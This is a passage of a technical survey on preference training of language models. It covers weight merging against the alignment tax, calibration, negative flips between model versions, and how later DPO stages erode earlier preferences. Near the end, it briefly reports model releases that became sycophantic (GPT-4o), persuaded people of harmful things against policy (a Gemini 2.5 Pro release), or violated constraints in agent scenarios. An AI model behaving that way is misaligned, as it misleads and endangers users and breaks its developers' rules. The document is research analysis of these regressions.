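Preference training often makes a model worse at things it could already do, such as translation, a loss researchers call the alignment tax. Lin and colleagues measured it on OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. They first trained the model on example conversations, then on the HH-RLHF preferences. In the second stage, they repeatedly sampled several answers, kept the one with the highest reward and fine-tuned the model on it. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and French-to-English translation got steadily worse, while common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined.

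The researchers then looked for the method that preserved the most ability at a given reward. They tested early stopping, L1 and L2 penalties, low-rank adaptation, and a penalty on changes to the model's outputs, among others. Averaging the weights of the models from before and after preference training gave a better trade-off than nearly all of them.

Averaging also did better than replay on two of three benchmarks, even when Lin and colleagues replayed up to four times as much old data as they had preference data. But this is weak evidence about replaying preference pairs, because the old data was OpenLLaMA's openly available pre-training text and their sample covered only about 0.01% of it. COPR, by default, keeps 5% of each earlier preference dataset.

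Their improved version, heterogeneous model averaging, uses different averaging ratios for different parts of the network. They divided OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time. Averaging only the block nearest the input improved both the reward and the general abilities, perhaps because all tasks share low-level features such as the representation of words. The method fixes the mean of the three ratios and searches for the combination with the highest reward. Using six or nine blocks worked slightly less well, and the researchers suspect that the extra ratios overfitted the reward.

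They tested this version on two 7-billion-parameter Zephyr models that other developers had already trained with DPO. The win rate is how often GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred a model's answer to GPT-4's answer on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark.

| Model | Win rate | Reading comprehension | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10% | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| The same, averaged | 9.32% | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
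| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3% | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
| The same, averaged | 11.5% | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

Every score rose slightly. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so even the larger gain in win rate amounts to about ten prompts. Lin and colleagues recommend a mean ratio of 0.2, which they say reduces the alignment tax without hurting alignment. By their formula, that ratio puts four fifths of the weight on the model from before preference training, which is hard to reconcile with no loss of alignment. Developers should test the whole range of ratios before adopting 0.2.

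### Merging once or at every step

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*, got worse results from a single merge. They trained two Qwen models and a Llama model with DPO and averaged each with its starting point. They also tried merging during training, with an optimiser that changes each step to

new weights = current weights + (1 − α) · S(update) + α · S(fine-tuning change)

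The fine-tuning change is the difference between the supervised fine-tuned model and the pre-trained one. S keeps a random fraction of the entries in this difference and sets the rest to zero. At every step, the optimiser adds a little more of the earlier fine-tuning to the policy, rather than pulling the policy back to its starting point. In tests on the smallest model, the best α for general benchmarks was 0.0000005, so 10,000 steps would add at most 0.5% of the fine-tuning change.

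| Model | Test | Before DPO | After DPO | One merge afterwards | Merging at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 3.99 | 4.79 | 3.83 | 4.84 |
| Qwen 1.8B | General benchmarks | 41.8 | 41.8 | 42.0 | 42.3 |
| Qwen 7B | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 10.71 | 11.66 | 10.01 | 11.94 |
| Qwen 7B | General benchmarks | 57.3 | 58.4 | 58.2 | 59.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 22.92 | 24.10 | 24.12 | 25.67 |
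| Llama 3 8B | General benchmarks | 57.7 | 58.0 | 56.8 | 59.3 |

A single merge erased both Qwen models' AlpacaEval gains from DPO and left their scores slightly below where they started. Llama kept its gain but lost 1.2 points on the general benchmarks. Merging at every step did better on both tests with all three models, though the smallest model's AlpacaEval score was only 0.05 points higher than after ordinary DPO.

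There was also little loss for merging to recover, since DPO didn't lower the general average for any of the three models. Some individual abilities did get worse. The smallest model's score on agent tasks fell from 70.8 to 67.5, and a single merge brought it back to 70.5.

Lu and colleagues also varied how often they merged, from every 5 steps to every 200. Merging less often lowered the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, much more than it lowered the general average. Frequent merging therefore seems to matter mainly for learning the new preferences. It requires keeping a second set of weights in memory throughout training.

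### Merging and overconfidence

Preference training can also distort a model's confidence. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident, and expected calibration error measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) compared pre-trained models with their released chat versions, which had received both supervised and preference training. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the calibration error of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 rose from 0.02 to 0.53, while its accuracy fell from 42.4% to 39.8%. All seven models compared became much worse calibrated.

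They then merged each pair at a range of ratios, which requires no training and no GPU. Their main method moves along an arc between the two sets of weights, but a straight-line average showed the same pattern. These are two of the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Test | Pre-trained accuracy | Chat accuracy | Merged accuracy | Chat calibration error | Merged calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
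| BBH, reasoning (α = 0.9) | 46.5% | 50.7% | 51.0% | 0.198 | 0.074 |
| GPQA, science (α = 0.7) | 31.5% | 29.1% | 33.0% | 0.320 | 0.065 |

The improvement in calibration is large and appeared across three model families. The accuracy gains in the table are less certain, because the differences from the better of the two original models are small and Hu and colleagues picked the best ratio after seeing the scores. The gains over the chat version were larger on MMLU-Pro, at more than 4 points for the 12- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma models. Weighting the two models equally was a good default across benchmarks.

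However, the merged models followed instructions less well as the pre-trained model's share grew, and they produced more toxic text. No merged model was less safe than the pre-trained one, but a developer who merges for better calibration can lose some of the benefit of safety training.

### Models trained side by side

Some of the best-known work on merging combines models trained in parallel. In WARM, Ramé and colleagues trained up to ten reward models on the same preference dataset, each with slightly different settings and the data in a different order, and averaged their weights. On a summarisation task, an automatic judge preferred the policy trained with the averaged reward model to one trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time. Part of the benefit comes from reducing the effect of wrong labels. Each run memorises these labels differently, so averaging the weights weakens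 the memorisation, whereas averaging the models' scores does not.

They also averaged checkpoints from a single training run, which is closer to averaging an older and a newer reward model. This worked less well because the early checkpoints were less accurate and the late ones were too similar to each other. Reward models trained on successive datasets would differ more than late checkpoints do, but the older one would still score new answers less accurately.

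Rewarded soups, an earlier method that Ramé also helped develop, merges policies. The developer trains one policy for each reward, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, starting each from the same model. Averaging the policies' parameters in different proportions then gives a range of compromises between the rewards without further training. To add a new reward, the developer trains another policy from the original starting point and includes it in the average, leaving the earlier policies unchanged. This suggests that when preference data arrives over time, a developer could train a separate policy on each dataset and merge them instead of training one policy on all the datasets in turn. But the rewards in these experiments were all available at the outset, so the results don't measure how well an average preserves earlier preferences as new ones arrive.

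*WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) comes closer by repeating the merge. Each round trains several policies in parallel, merges them, and moves the result part of the way back towards the round's starting model. The next round begins from there. The KL penalty also uses a moving reference model, which shifts 1% of the way towards the current policy at every step. The starting model's share of that reference is 37% after 100 steps and under 1% after 500, so the penalty soon stops protecting the original behaviour, and preserving it depends on the final move back towards the starting model. With a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, repeated rounds gave higher rewards for the same KL divergence. However, every round used the same reward model and prompts, so no new preferences were introduced between rounds.

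### Merging across rounds of DPO

*TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026) merges models from successive rounds of preference training. In iterative DPO, the policy writes new answers after each round, a judge compares them, and the policy from the last round becomes the reference for the next. Errors in the labels can then build up over the rounds. TPMM-DPO instead uses a weighted average of all the checkpoints so far as the reference. It freezes the checkpoints and learns only how much each one counts in the average, by raising the merged model's probability of the preferred answers. An extra loss term stops one checkpoint from taking all the weight.

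Fu and Xue ran three rounds with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on HH-RLHF's helpfulness prompts and flipped 10% of the labels at random. A reward model supplied the labels after the first round. GPT-4.1-nano compared the trained models' answers with those of the model before DPO. All the methods are identical in the first round, so they share a win rate of 56.8%.

| Reference model | Win rate after round 2 | Win rate after round 3 |
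|---|---|---|
| Latest policy | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| Equal average of checkpoints | 62.4% | 63.7% |
| Learned average of checkpoints | 62.9% | 68.4% |

Merging prevented the decline in the third round, and learned weights did better than equal ones. Apart from noise, the labels reflected the same preferences in every round, so the experiment tests stability under noisy labels, not whether the policy remembers an earlier preference after learning a different one.

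One result hints at how merging would handle a change of opinion. When Fu and Xue flipped 70% of the labels, so that the data mostly favoured the worse answers, the win rate of ordinary iterative DPO fell to 42.8%, while that of the merged method, TPMM-DPO, fell only to 46.4%. They count this as robustness. If the flipped labels had reflected a real change in what people wanted, the same result would mean that merging slowed the policy's learning.

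An equal average of checkpoints from successive datasets keeps the least of the changes learned from the newest preferences. Suppose training on three datasets in turn changes the model's weights by Δ1, Δ2 and Δ3. The first checkpoint contains only Δ1, the second contains Δ1 and Δ2, and the third contains all three, so their equal average keeps all of Δ1, two thirds of Δ2 and one third of Δ3. Learning the averaging coefficients can correct this, but the result depends on the data used to learn them. If the developer uses only the newest comparisons, older checkpoints count only to the extent that they help with those comparisons.

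In *Parameter-Efficient Checkpoint Merging via Metrics-Weighted Averaging*, Yu and Choi (2025) merged checkpoints from a single run on HH-RLHF, giving more weight to those with a lower training loss. Their best merge scored about 1% higher than the final checkpoint on tests of toxicity and truthfulness. They chose it by comparing many merges on those same tests, which could account for much of this small gain.

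### General abilities and earlier preferences

The evidence that merging restores general abilities is fairly good. Lin and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both found this with different models and benchmarks, and the recovery in calibration is too large to be explained by choosing the best merging ratio. But Lu and colleagues found that merging can erase the entire gain from preference training, so developers have to measure both that gain and general abilities. Average scores can also hide negative flips, which are cases that the earlier model handled well and the merged model does not.

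None of these experiments tests whether merging preserves earlier preferences. Lin and colleagues say that they study the loss of pre-trained abilities, while most work on continual learning follows a sequence of tasks. A direct test would be to train a model on one preference dataset and then another, average the two checkpoints, and evaluate the averaged model on both datasets. LifeAlign's tests of weight editing come closest, but that method reduces only the part of each new weight change that overlaps with earlier ones, so the results don't carry over to plain averaging.

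There are still reasons to expect some retention. The toxicity results of Hu and colleagues suggest that merging brings back an earlier model's behaviour in general, including behaviour that preference training had removed. If the earlier model had itself been trained on preferences, merging should bring those back too. The accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' unprotected reward model on the relationships forum fell from 74.4% to 69.7% after the second dataset. If linear mode connectivity held between the two checkpoints, a model halfway between them would score roughly 72.05% or more there, about the same as the 72.0% from the MAS penalty. The loss of accuracy on the other forums is harder to predict, because Zhang and colleagues didn't report the first checkpoint's scores on them.

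Averaging handles reversed judgments poorly. In the earlier example, the old comparisons imply a score gap of 2.20 in favour of answer A, and the new ones imply a gap of 1.39 in favour of answer B. If the gap changes linearly with the weights, the model halfway between the two favours A by 0.41 and gives it a 60% chance of winning, although 80% of people now prefer B. The averaged model favours B only if α is above 0.61, and even at α = 0.8 it gives A a 34% chance. Raising α further would favour B more strongly but, as with the EWC penalty, would also weaken the protection of every other older preference.

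## Negative flips and backward compatibility

Average accuracy and backward transfer are aggregates, so a case that an update fixes cancels out one that it breaks, even though users may still notice the broken case. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (Cai, Mansimov and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a virtual assistant that stops understanding a user's favourite way of asking about local traffic. That user will think the assistant has got worse, even if it has improved at everything else. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) adds that users form a picture of what a model can do and have to revise it after every update. It even suggests there is some value in a new model repeating the old one's mistakes, since users may have found ways to cope with them.

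On this view, developers should compare the old and new models case by case. A negative flip is a case that the old model handles correctly and the new one gets wrong. A backward-compatible update has few negative flips.

### Counting what an update breaks

The negative flip rate is the share of all test cases that the old model gets right and the new model gets wrong. Cai and colleagues introduced the negative flip impact, which divides this rate by the new model's error rate to give the share of the new model's errors that the old model didn't make.

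Suppose the old model gets 70 of 100 cases right and the new one gets 74. If the update fixed 14 cases and broke 10, the flip rate is 10% and the impact, the share of the new model's errors that the update introduced, is 10/26 = 38%. An update that fixed four cases and broke none would have the same accuracy and a flip rate of zero. Some researchers instead divide by the number of cases the old model got right, which gives 10/70 = 14%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) does this and also calls the result the negative flip rate, so rates from different papers are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

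For a reward model, a negative flip is a preference pair that the old model ranked correctly and the new one ranks incorrectly. Published accuracies put only loose bounds on the number of flips. When the accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' unprotected reward model fell from 74.4% to 69.7% on the relationships forum, at least 4.7% of the pairs must have flipped. The share could be as high as 30.3%, if the old model was right about every pair that the new one got wrong.

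Counting negative flips also leaves out some of the damage. If a reward model's margin on a pair shrinks from 2.0 to 0.1, the probability it gives to the labeller's choice falls from 88% to 52%, but the ranking is unchanged. Bhandari and colleagues point out that damage in preference training may appear as shrinking margins like this.

### From photo collections to language models

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, defined negative flips for image classifiers as mistakes a new model makes on inputs the old model got right, such as when updated photo software mislabels old pictures that the previous version labeled correctly. They found flips even between two copies of one network, trained on the same images from different random starting weights. Both copies reached 78.3% accuracy but differed on 10.4% of the test images. If the differences split evenly,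 replacing one copy with the other would cause negative flips on 5.2% of the images.

Cai and colleagues saw the same effect in models that analyse the grammar of sentences. When they changed only the random seed, 10% to 20% of the new model's errors were negative flips. Pooled retraining therefore has a drawback that average accuracy doesn't show. A developer who trains a new reward model from scratch each time will probably get somewhat different mistakes, even with every old pair still in the data. Starting from the previous model's weights may reduce this, though these experiments didn't test it.

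To reduce flips, Yan and colleagues used focal distillation, which trains a new model to reproduce an old model's outputs and gives extra weight to the examples the old model got right. Between two training runs of the same network, it cut the flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the new model's error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%.

Researchers then applied the idea to text. *Improving Prediction Backward-Compatibility in NLP Model Upgrade with Gated Fusion* (Lai, Mansimov and colleagues, 2023) runs the old and new models together and trains a small network to set the weight each gets. This cut flips by 62% on average over three classification tasks without lowering accuracy, but the developer has to keep running the old model or store its outputs. In more recent work on classifiers, *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reports that flips are most likely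 when a new version has to distinguish more classes, and that protecting the old classes can leave the new ones underfitted, a trade-off between stability and plasticity.

### MUSCLE and its compatibility adapter

Echterhoff and colleagues studied the effects of replacing an application's base model. They took pairs of open models, such as Llama 1 and Llama 2, and fine-tuned both versions on the same task with low-rank adapters. They report that flip rates can exceed 60%, though the rates in their tables range from 2% to 12% on multiple-choice and maths questions and from 33% to 55% on summaries of conversations.

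A high negative flip rate on summarization is weak evidence that the newer model is worse, because any drop in a summary's word overlap with a reference summary counts as a flip. From Llama 1 to Llama 2, 49% of summaries flipped, although the average overlap barely changed (32.06 to 32.28). Two equally good models that word their summaries differently would have a similar flip rate.

They also found more flips when the overall gain was small. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding, the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2 raised accuracy by only 0.2 points and had a flip rate of 10.3%. The update from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 raised accuracy from 32.4% to 69.8% and had a flip rate of 2.5%. Part of the difference arises because Phi 1 had few correct answers to lose. Yan and colleagues suggest correcting for this by dividing the flip rate by the product of the old model's accuracy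 and the new model's error rate, which is the flip rate expected if the two models' errors were unrelated. This gives 52% for Llama and 25% for Phi, so the pattern holds after the correction, at least for these two updates.

To reduce flips, Echterhoff and colleagues train a third adapter, the compatibility adapter, for the new base model. It starts as a copy of the new model's task adapter and trains further on the same task data. At each token, if the adapter currently predicts the correct next token, training pulls its probabilities towards those of the new model, and otherwise towards those of the old one. The old model is needed only during training. In the Llama update on PIQA, a test of everyday reasoning, this rule cut flips by 34%, compared with 20% for the seemingly more sensible rule of following the old model only where the old model was right.

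On HellaSwag, the adapter cut Llama's flip rate from 10.3% to 6.1% and raised accuracy from 72.9% to 79.5%. Some of that reduction reflects the higher accuracy, because a model that makes fewer errors has fewer chances to flip, but the error rate fell by only 24% while the flip rate fell by 41%. The method helps little when the old model is weak. Phi 1 solved 3.4% of a set of school maths problems, and pulling Phi 1.5 towards the older model lowered accuracy from 30.0% to 27.0% and barely changed the flip rate.

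### FlipGuard

None of MUSCLE's updates involved preference training on new comparisons. *FlipGuard* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) detects flips during preference training and applies a penalty only where it finds one. In one example, a model that could list some of the toughest questions in the world avoids giving a direct answer after preference training.

Preference data has no correct answers to check against, so the method needs another way to tell when the policy has got worse. Under PPO, the reward model scores the policy's answer to a prompt and the answer from the model before preference training. The prompt counts as a flip if the earlier model's answer scores higher by more than a margin ε, set to 0.1 in the main experiments.

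DPO has no reward model and generates no answers during training, so Zhu and colleagues use its implicit reward, β · log(policy(y)/reference(y)) + β · log Z, with the starting model as the reference. They compare the reward of the preferred answer y under the starting model and under the current policy. The Z terms cancel, and with β absorbed into ε the test becomes

log starting(y) − log policy(y) > ε

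The method therefore counts a flip whenever training has made the preferred answer noticeably less probable than it was at the start. This can happen while the DPO loss falls. Suppose the preferred answer's log-probability drops from −40 to −42 and the rejected answer's drops from −45 to −60. The margin grows by 13, so the loss falls, but the preferred answer is now about seven times less likely.

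The full loss is

preference loss − γ · (1 if the case is a flip, otherwise 0) · log policy(y)

Zhu and colleagues derive the second term from the KL divergence between the starting model and the policy, but in practice it is ordinary supervised training on one answer. For PPO, that is the starting model's better-scoring answer. For DPO, it is the preferred answer in the dataset, so the starting model determines only when the penalty applies. At the usual γ of 0.01, the flip in the example adds 0.42 to the loss.

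They tested the method on four preference datasets, mostly with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. At evaluation, a flip is a test prompt on which a judge rates the trained model's answer below the starting model's. The judges were a reward model, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 Turbo. The "plain distillation" column applies the same supervised penalty to every pair, without checking for flips. These are the flip rates for DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of varied instructions, and on Reddit summaries:

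| Dataset | Judge | DPO alone | With plain distillation | With FlipGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Reward model | 55.9% | 46.3% | 46.7% |
| UltraFeedback | Llama 3 70B | 24.1% | 23.5% | 20.6% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 Turbo | 39.9% | 32.2% | 31.9% |
| Summaries | Reward model | 39.8% | 23.5% | 26.7% |
| Summaries | Llama 3 70B | 32.3% | 20.4% | 15.7% |
| Summaries | GPT-4 Turbo | 48.2% | 34.1% | 23.1% |

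FlipGuard reduced flips in every row. The differences are much more informative than the absolute flip rates, because the three judges put the flip rate of the same DPO model on UltraFeedback anywhere from 24.1% to 55.9%. The reward model put it at 46.7%, but it also rated 49.7% of the answers as better than before. Comparing two batches of answers sampled from a single model would give a similar near-even split, so the 46.7% doesn't mean that training spoiled nearly half the answers.

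Plain distillation did slightly better than FlipGuard by the reward model's scores on UltraFeedback and clearly better on summaries, where its win rate was also higher (74.7% against 70.5%). The other two judges preferred FlipGuard on both datasets. So checking for flips probably helps, but much of the benefit comes from adding any supervised loss on good answers. This is clearest in school maths, where DPO on UltraFeedback cut the model's score from 39.9% to 5.5%, while plain distillation kept it at 24.0% and FlipGuard at 24.7%. FlipGuard sometimes made results worse. With DPO on HH-RLHF, it lowered the trained model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo, from 50.0% to 44.1%.

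The main limitation of the FlipGuard results for successive preference datasets is that the main experiments started from a model with supervised training but no preference training. The flips therefore reflect damage from preference training rather than the loss of preferences learned in an earlier round. The closest test started from Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had already trained on its own comparisons. FlipGuard changed that model's flip rate, as scored by the reward model, from 35.9% to 34.8% with DPO and from 31.1% to 31.5% with PPO. The reductions were larger for Llama 3 70B, at 1.9 and 3.8 points.

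FlipGuard also checks only the prompts in the current training data. To protect answers to D1's prompts, a developer would have to include some of those prompts while training on D2. Under PPO, this would require less data than ordinary replay, because the check needs only the prompts and the earlier model's answers, not labels.

### Did ChatGPT get worse in 2023?

In the first half of 2023, many users became convinced that GPT-4 was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions on the same questions. In the first version of the study, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

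All 500 numbers in the original test were prime. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) ran the models on 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They concluded that the study showed a change in behaviour (what a model does in response to a particular prompt) but gave no evidence of a loss of capability (what the model can do). Pre-training gives a model its capabilities, while regular fine-tuning can change its behaviour drastically and leave those capabilities intact.

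When Chen and colleagues added 500 composites, accuracy still fell, but by less, from 84.0% to 51.1%. If the March version still got about 97.6% of the primes right, it must have got about 70% of the composites right, which is better than always guessing "prime". The two tests are consistent because Narayanan and Kapoor had removed numbers with small factors, while more than half of the composites in Chen and colleagues' range are even.

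The drop still looks like a change in behaviour. The prompt included an instruction to think step by step, but the June version did not follow it, and its answers averaged 3.9 characters, compared with 638 in March. Without that instruction, the March version scored only 59.6%.

The distinction between a change in behaviour and a loss of ability matters less to users because, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept, either can break a working product. In the coding test, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran as written fell from 52% in March to 10% in June because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 70% of the June programs passed, so GPT-4 had become better at the problems even though the update made it worse for anyone whose software ran its output directly.

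Some of the study's figures put limits on flip rates, which it didn't report. On a US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, and 12.2% of its answers changed. Between 4.2% and 8.2% of the questions therefore flipped from right to wrong, so between about a quarter and a half of the June version's errors were new. Some changes of this kind happen by chance. When Chen and colleagues ran the same version of GPT-3.5 twice on an opinion survey, 3% to 7% of the answers differed, compared with 27% between versions.

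### Regressions between later releases

Negative flips still occur as models improve. Sheng and Lu compared successive instruction-tuned releases of Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen 2.5 correctly chose the blue whale, but Qwen 3 chose the howler monkey. Sheng and Lu also looked for a signal that would predict such flips, so that a developer could send risky questions back to the old model. No signal worked best for every update, but the new model's confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler maths, while differences between the two models' probabilities helped more often on harder maths and code.

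Safety behaviour also improves in some model updates and worsens in others. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) ran older and newer models from nine product families through the same 40 scenarios. The rate of violations fell in five families and rose in four, with the strongest evidence of an increase in GPT and Grok. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tested three 2025 releases of Gemini 2.5 Pro on requests to persuade people of harmful things. The May release attempted this on extreme topics at a very high rate, contrary to Google's own policy, and the June release did so far less often. The best-known regression of 2025 was the April update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI later rolled back. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites it as a case of extreme sycophancy.

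*The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) suggests more continuity, finding that refusal behaviour differs less between generations of one model family than between families. But it covers only a few generations per family, and a steady refusal rate can hide flips, since a model can refuse 10% of questions before and after an update without refusing the same ones. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less often than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model refused slightly more. All these releases differ in much more than their preference data, so the comparisons can't show how much new preference training contributed.

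The same problem affects the automatic judges that developers use to label preference pairs and count flips. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied language models that judge whether a document answers a search query. GPT-5 Mini disagreed with people on 28.0% of the judgments where GPT-4o Mini had agreed with them, though a different prompt reduced this to 11.5%. A developer who upgrades the judge and the policy together can't tell which caused a flip.

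### Flips that the developer wants

A negative flip is a fault only if the old answer is still right. Between March and June 2023, the share of sensitive questions that GPT-4 answered directly fell from 21% to 5%, probably because OpenAI had strengthened its safety training. Chen and colleagues chose questions that a model isn't supposed to answer directly, so the drop counts as progress on their test, but it would count as negative flips on a test that rewarded direct answers.

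Suppose a developer has a test set of 1,000 old preference pairs, and people have since reversed their judgment on 40 that the old reward model ranks correctly. An update that learns all 40 reversals but misranks 20 other pairs the old model got right has a measured negative flip rate of 6%, although only 2% of the pairs are real losses. A developer with a 3% limit would reject this update and keep the outdated model. If the developer relabels the 40 pairs first, they count as improvements.

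FlipGuard avoids part of this problem because it uses current preferences to decide which old answers to protect. Under DPO, it protects only answers that the new labellers prefer. Under PPO, the current reward model scores both answers, so FlipGuard does not protect an old answer that is no longer preferred if the reward model has learned the change. But if the reward model has forgotten a preference that still holds, it will score the old answer too low, and FlipGuard will miss a genuine flip.

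Another approach is to specify in advance which changes are allowed. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) teaches a model that answers questions about images to abstain when a question has no answer. The method can replace an answer only with an abstention, and it sets the abstention threshold by measuring how many previously correct answers would be lost on held-out images. This works because abstentions are easy to recognise. When a reward model reverses a preference, its output doesn't show whether the change was intended, so the developer first has to decide which old judgments should change, which requires evidence of what people want now.

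## How much later preference training erases earlier preferences

Replay, weight penalties and constraints take up storage or computation, or reduce the model's ability to learn, so a developer should use them only if training without them would do real harm. Researchers disagree about how much harm that does. In tests of CPPO and COPR, the losses were a few hundredths on scales from 0 to 1, but those tests were meant to compare protective methods. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measure the loss itself, and their results range from no loss to a loss of two thirds of what the model learned from the first dataset.

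### Two objectives in both orders

Bhandari and colleagues ran the most direct test. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on one objective and then on a second, without any of the first objective's data. They tried both orders for pairs of objectives from four preference datasets. Each stage was a single pass over 1,900 to 9,000 preference pairs, and they tested on 422 to 1,000 held-out pairs.

Accuracy is again the share of pairs on which the policy has moved towards the preferred answer compared with the original Llama model, so 50% means no net change.

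| Dataset | First objective, then second | First objective's score after training on the second alone | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness, harmlessness | 38.1% | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 41.1% | 67.0% | 61.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence, verbosity | 51.2% | 66.0% | 57.0% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, coherence | 45.3% | 86.1% | 80.1% |
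| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness, harmlessness | 51.4% | 67.3% | 57.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 73.5% | 95.6% | 95.9% |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction-following, honesty | 85.8% | 85.1% | 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty, instruction-following | 84.3% | 82.4% | 84.1% |

Scores on the first objective fell by 5.6 to 10.7 points in five of the eight runs and rose slightly in the other three. The largest drop was in helpfulness after harmlessness training on HH-RLHF, where only 5.4 of the 16.1 points gained over the original model remained.

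The average margin on those pairs fell further, from 0.731 to 0.228. The margin is β times the change in the log-odds of the preferred answer against the rejected one, and β was 0.3. So for a typical pair, the first stage increased those odds about elevenfold, and the second stage reduced that increase to about twofold. In the reverse order, the harmlessness margin fell less, from 0.925 to 0.707.

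The third column comes from the runs in the opposite order and distinguishes the runs with a loss from those without. In the three runs without a loss, training on the second objective alone had already moved the original model towards the first. The two UltraFeedback objectives overlap so much that training on either one taught the model both. In the other five runs, the second objective alone had pushed the model away from the first or barely affected it. Losses were similar for neutral and opposed objectives, at 9.0 and 9.9 points respectively. Eight runs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could easily check whether a new objective supports the old one by training a copy of the original model on the new pairs alone and testing it on the old ones.

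The researchers attribute the stability of PKU-SafeRLHF's harmlessness score to a strong training signal. Many of the dataset's harmlessness pairs contrast a refusal with a clearly unsafe answer, and the first stage produced an average margin of 14.1. But the helpfulness data that followed also favoured mostly benign answers and moved the original model towards harmlessness, so the experiment doesn't show whether a strong preference would survive training that opposes it.

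The average margin can be misleading. When harmlessness training came second on this dataset, the average helpfulness margin rose from 0.622 to 1.230, while helpfulness accuracy fell by 9.9 points. Both can happen if most pairs lose a little and a few gain a lot. For example, if nine pairs lose 0.5 each and a tenth gains 10, the average rises by 0.55.

The study did not train a model on both objectives at once, which makes the losses harder to interpret. Such a pooled model might also score lower on helpfulness than a model trained on helpfulness alone, because some requests force a choice between helping and avoiding harm. Preventing forgetting could not recover the part of the loss caused by this conflict. LifeAlign's tests suggest that this part is small, since pooled training scored almost as high on helpfulness as training on helpfulness alone.

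### Which pairs lost ground

Bhandari and colleagues also tracked individual pairs across stages. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's average log-probability per token from the preferred answer's, without reference to the original model. In the HH-RLHF run with harmlessness second, this difference increased during the second stage for 39% of the helpfulness pairs and decreased for most of the rest. In the UltraFeedback runs, it increased for about 80% of pairs.

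They then sorted the pairs into quarters by the size of the gap after the first stage. In the same HH-RLHF run, the quarter with the widest gaps lost 0.093 on average, while the quarter with the narrowest lost nothing. On UltraFeedback, the widest gaps grew the most. The researchers conclude that later training acts selectively. Simple fading would produce much the same pattern, though, because the pairs with the widest gaps have the most to lose. Some of those pairs also reached the top quarter only because the first stage overshot on them, and their gaps would tend to shrink whatever the later training. For users, losses concentrated among wide gaps are less harmful, since those gaps can shrink somewhat without the policy starting to favour the rejected answer.

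The choice of measure can reverse the result. In the HelpSteer2 run with coherence second, the gap per token widened for 61% of the verbosity pairs, although accuracy on verbosity relative to the original model fell by 6 points. Length affects whole-answer measures and per-token averages differently, and it accounts for much of the difference between the answers in a verbosity pair.

### Gradients at right angles

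Bhandari and colleagues tested whether these losses occur because the second objective pulls the weights in the opposite direction to the first. At intervals during the second stage, they computed the gradient on a fixed batch of old pairs and measured the cosine of the angle between it and the gradient on the new pairs. The cosine is −1 for opposite directions, 0 for right angles and 1 for the same direction. Across the eight runs, the average cosine was between −0.007 and +0.028.

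This is good evidence that the new updates don't directly oppose the old gradient, at least in the trained adapter weights. But hundreds of small steps at right angles to the old gradient can still raise the old loss, because the loss curves. Suppose the old loss is ½(x² + y²) and the weights are at (3, 0), where the loss is 4.5. The gradient there points along x, so a step of 1 along y is at right angles to it, but the step still raises the loss to 5.

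The orthogonal gradient method in *HPSv3++* removes the part of each update that opposes the old gradient. With a cosine of −0.007, that part is only 0.7% of the update's length, so removing it would leave training almost unchanged. A penalty scaled by the curvature of the old loss, such as EWC's, addresses this kind of damage more directly. However, the measurements came from only five to eight points in each run, and a single batch gives a noisy gradient.

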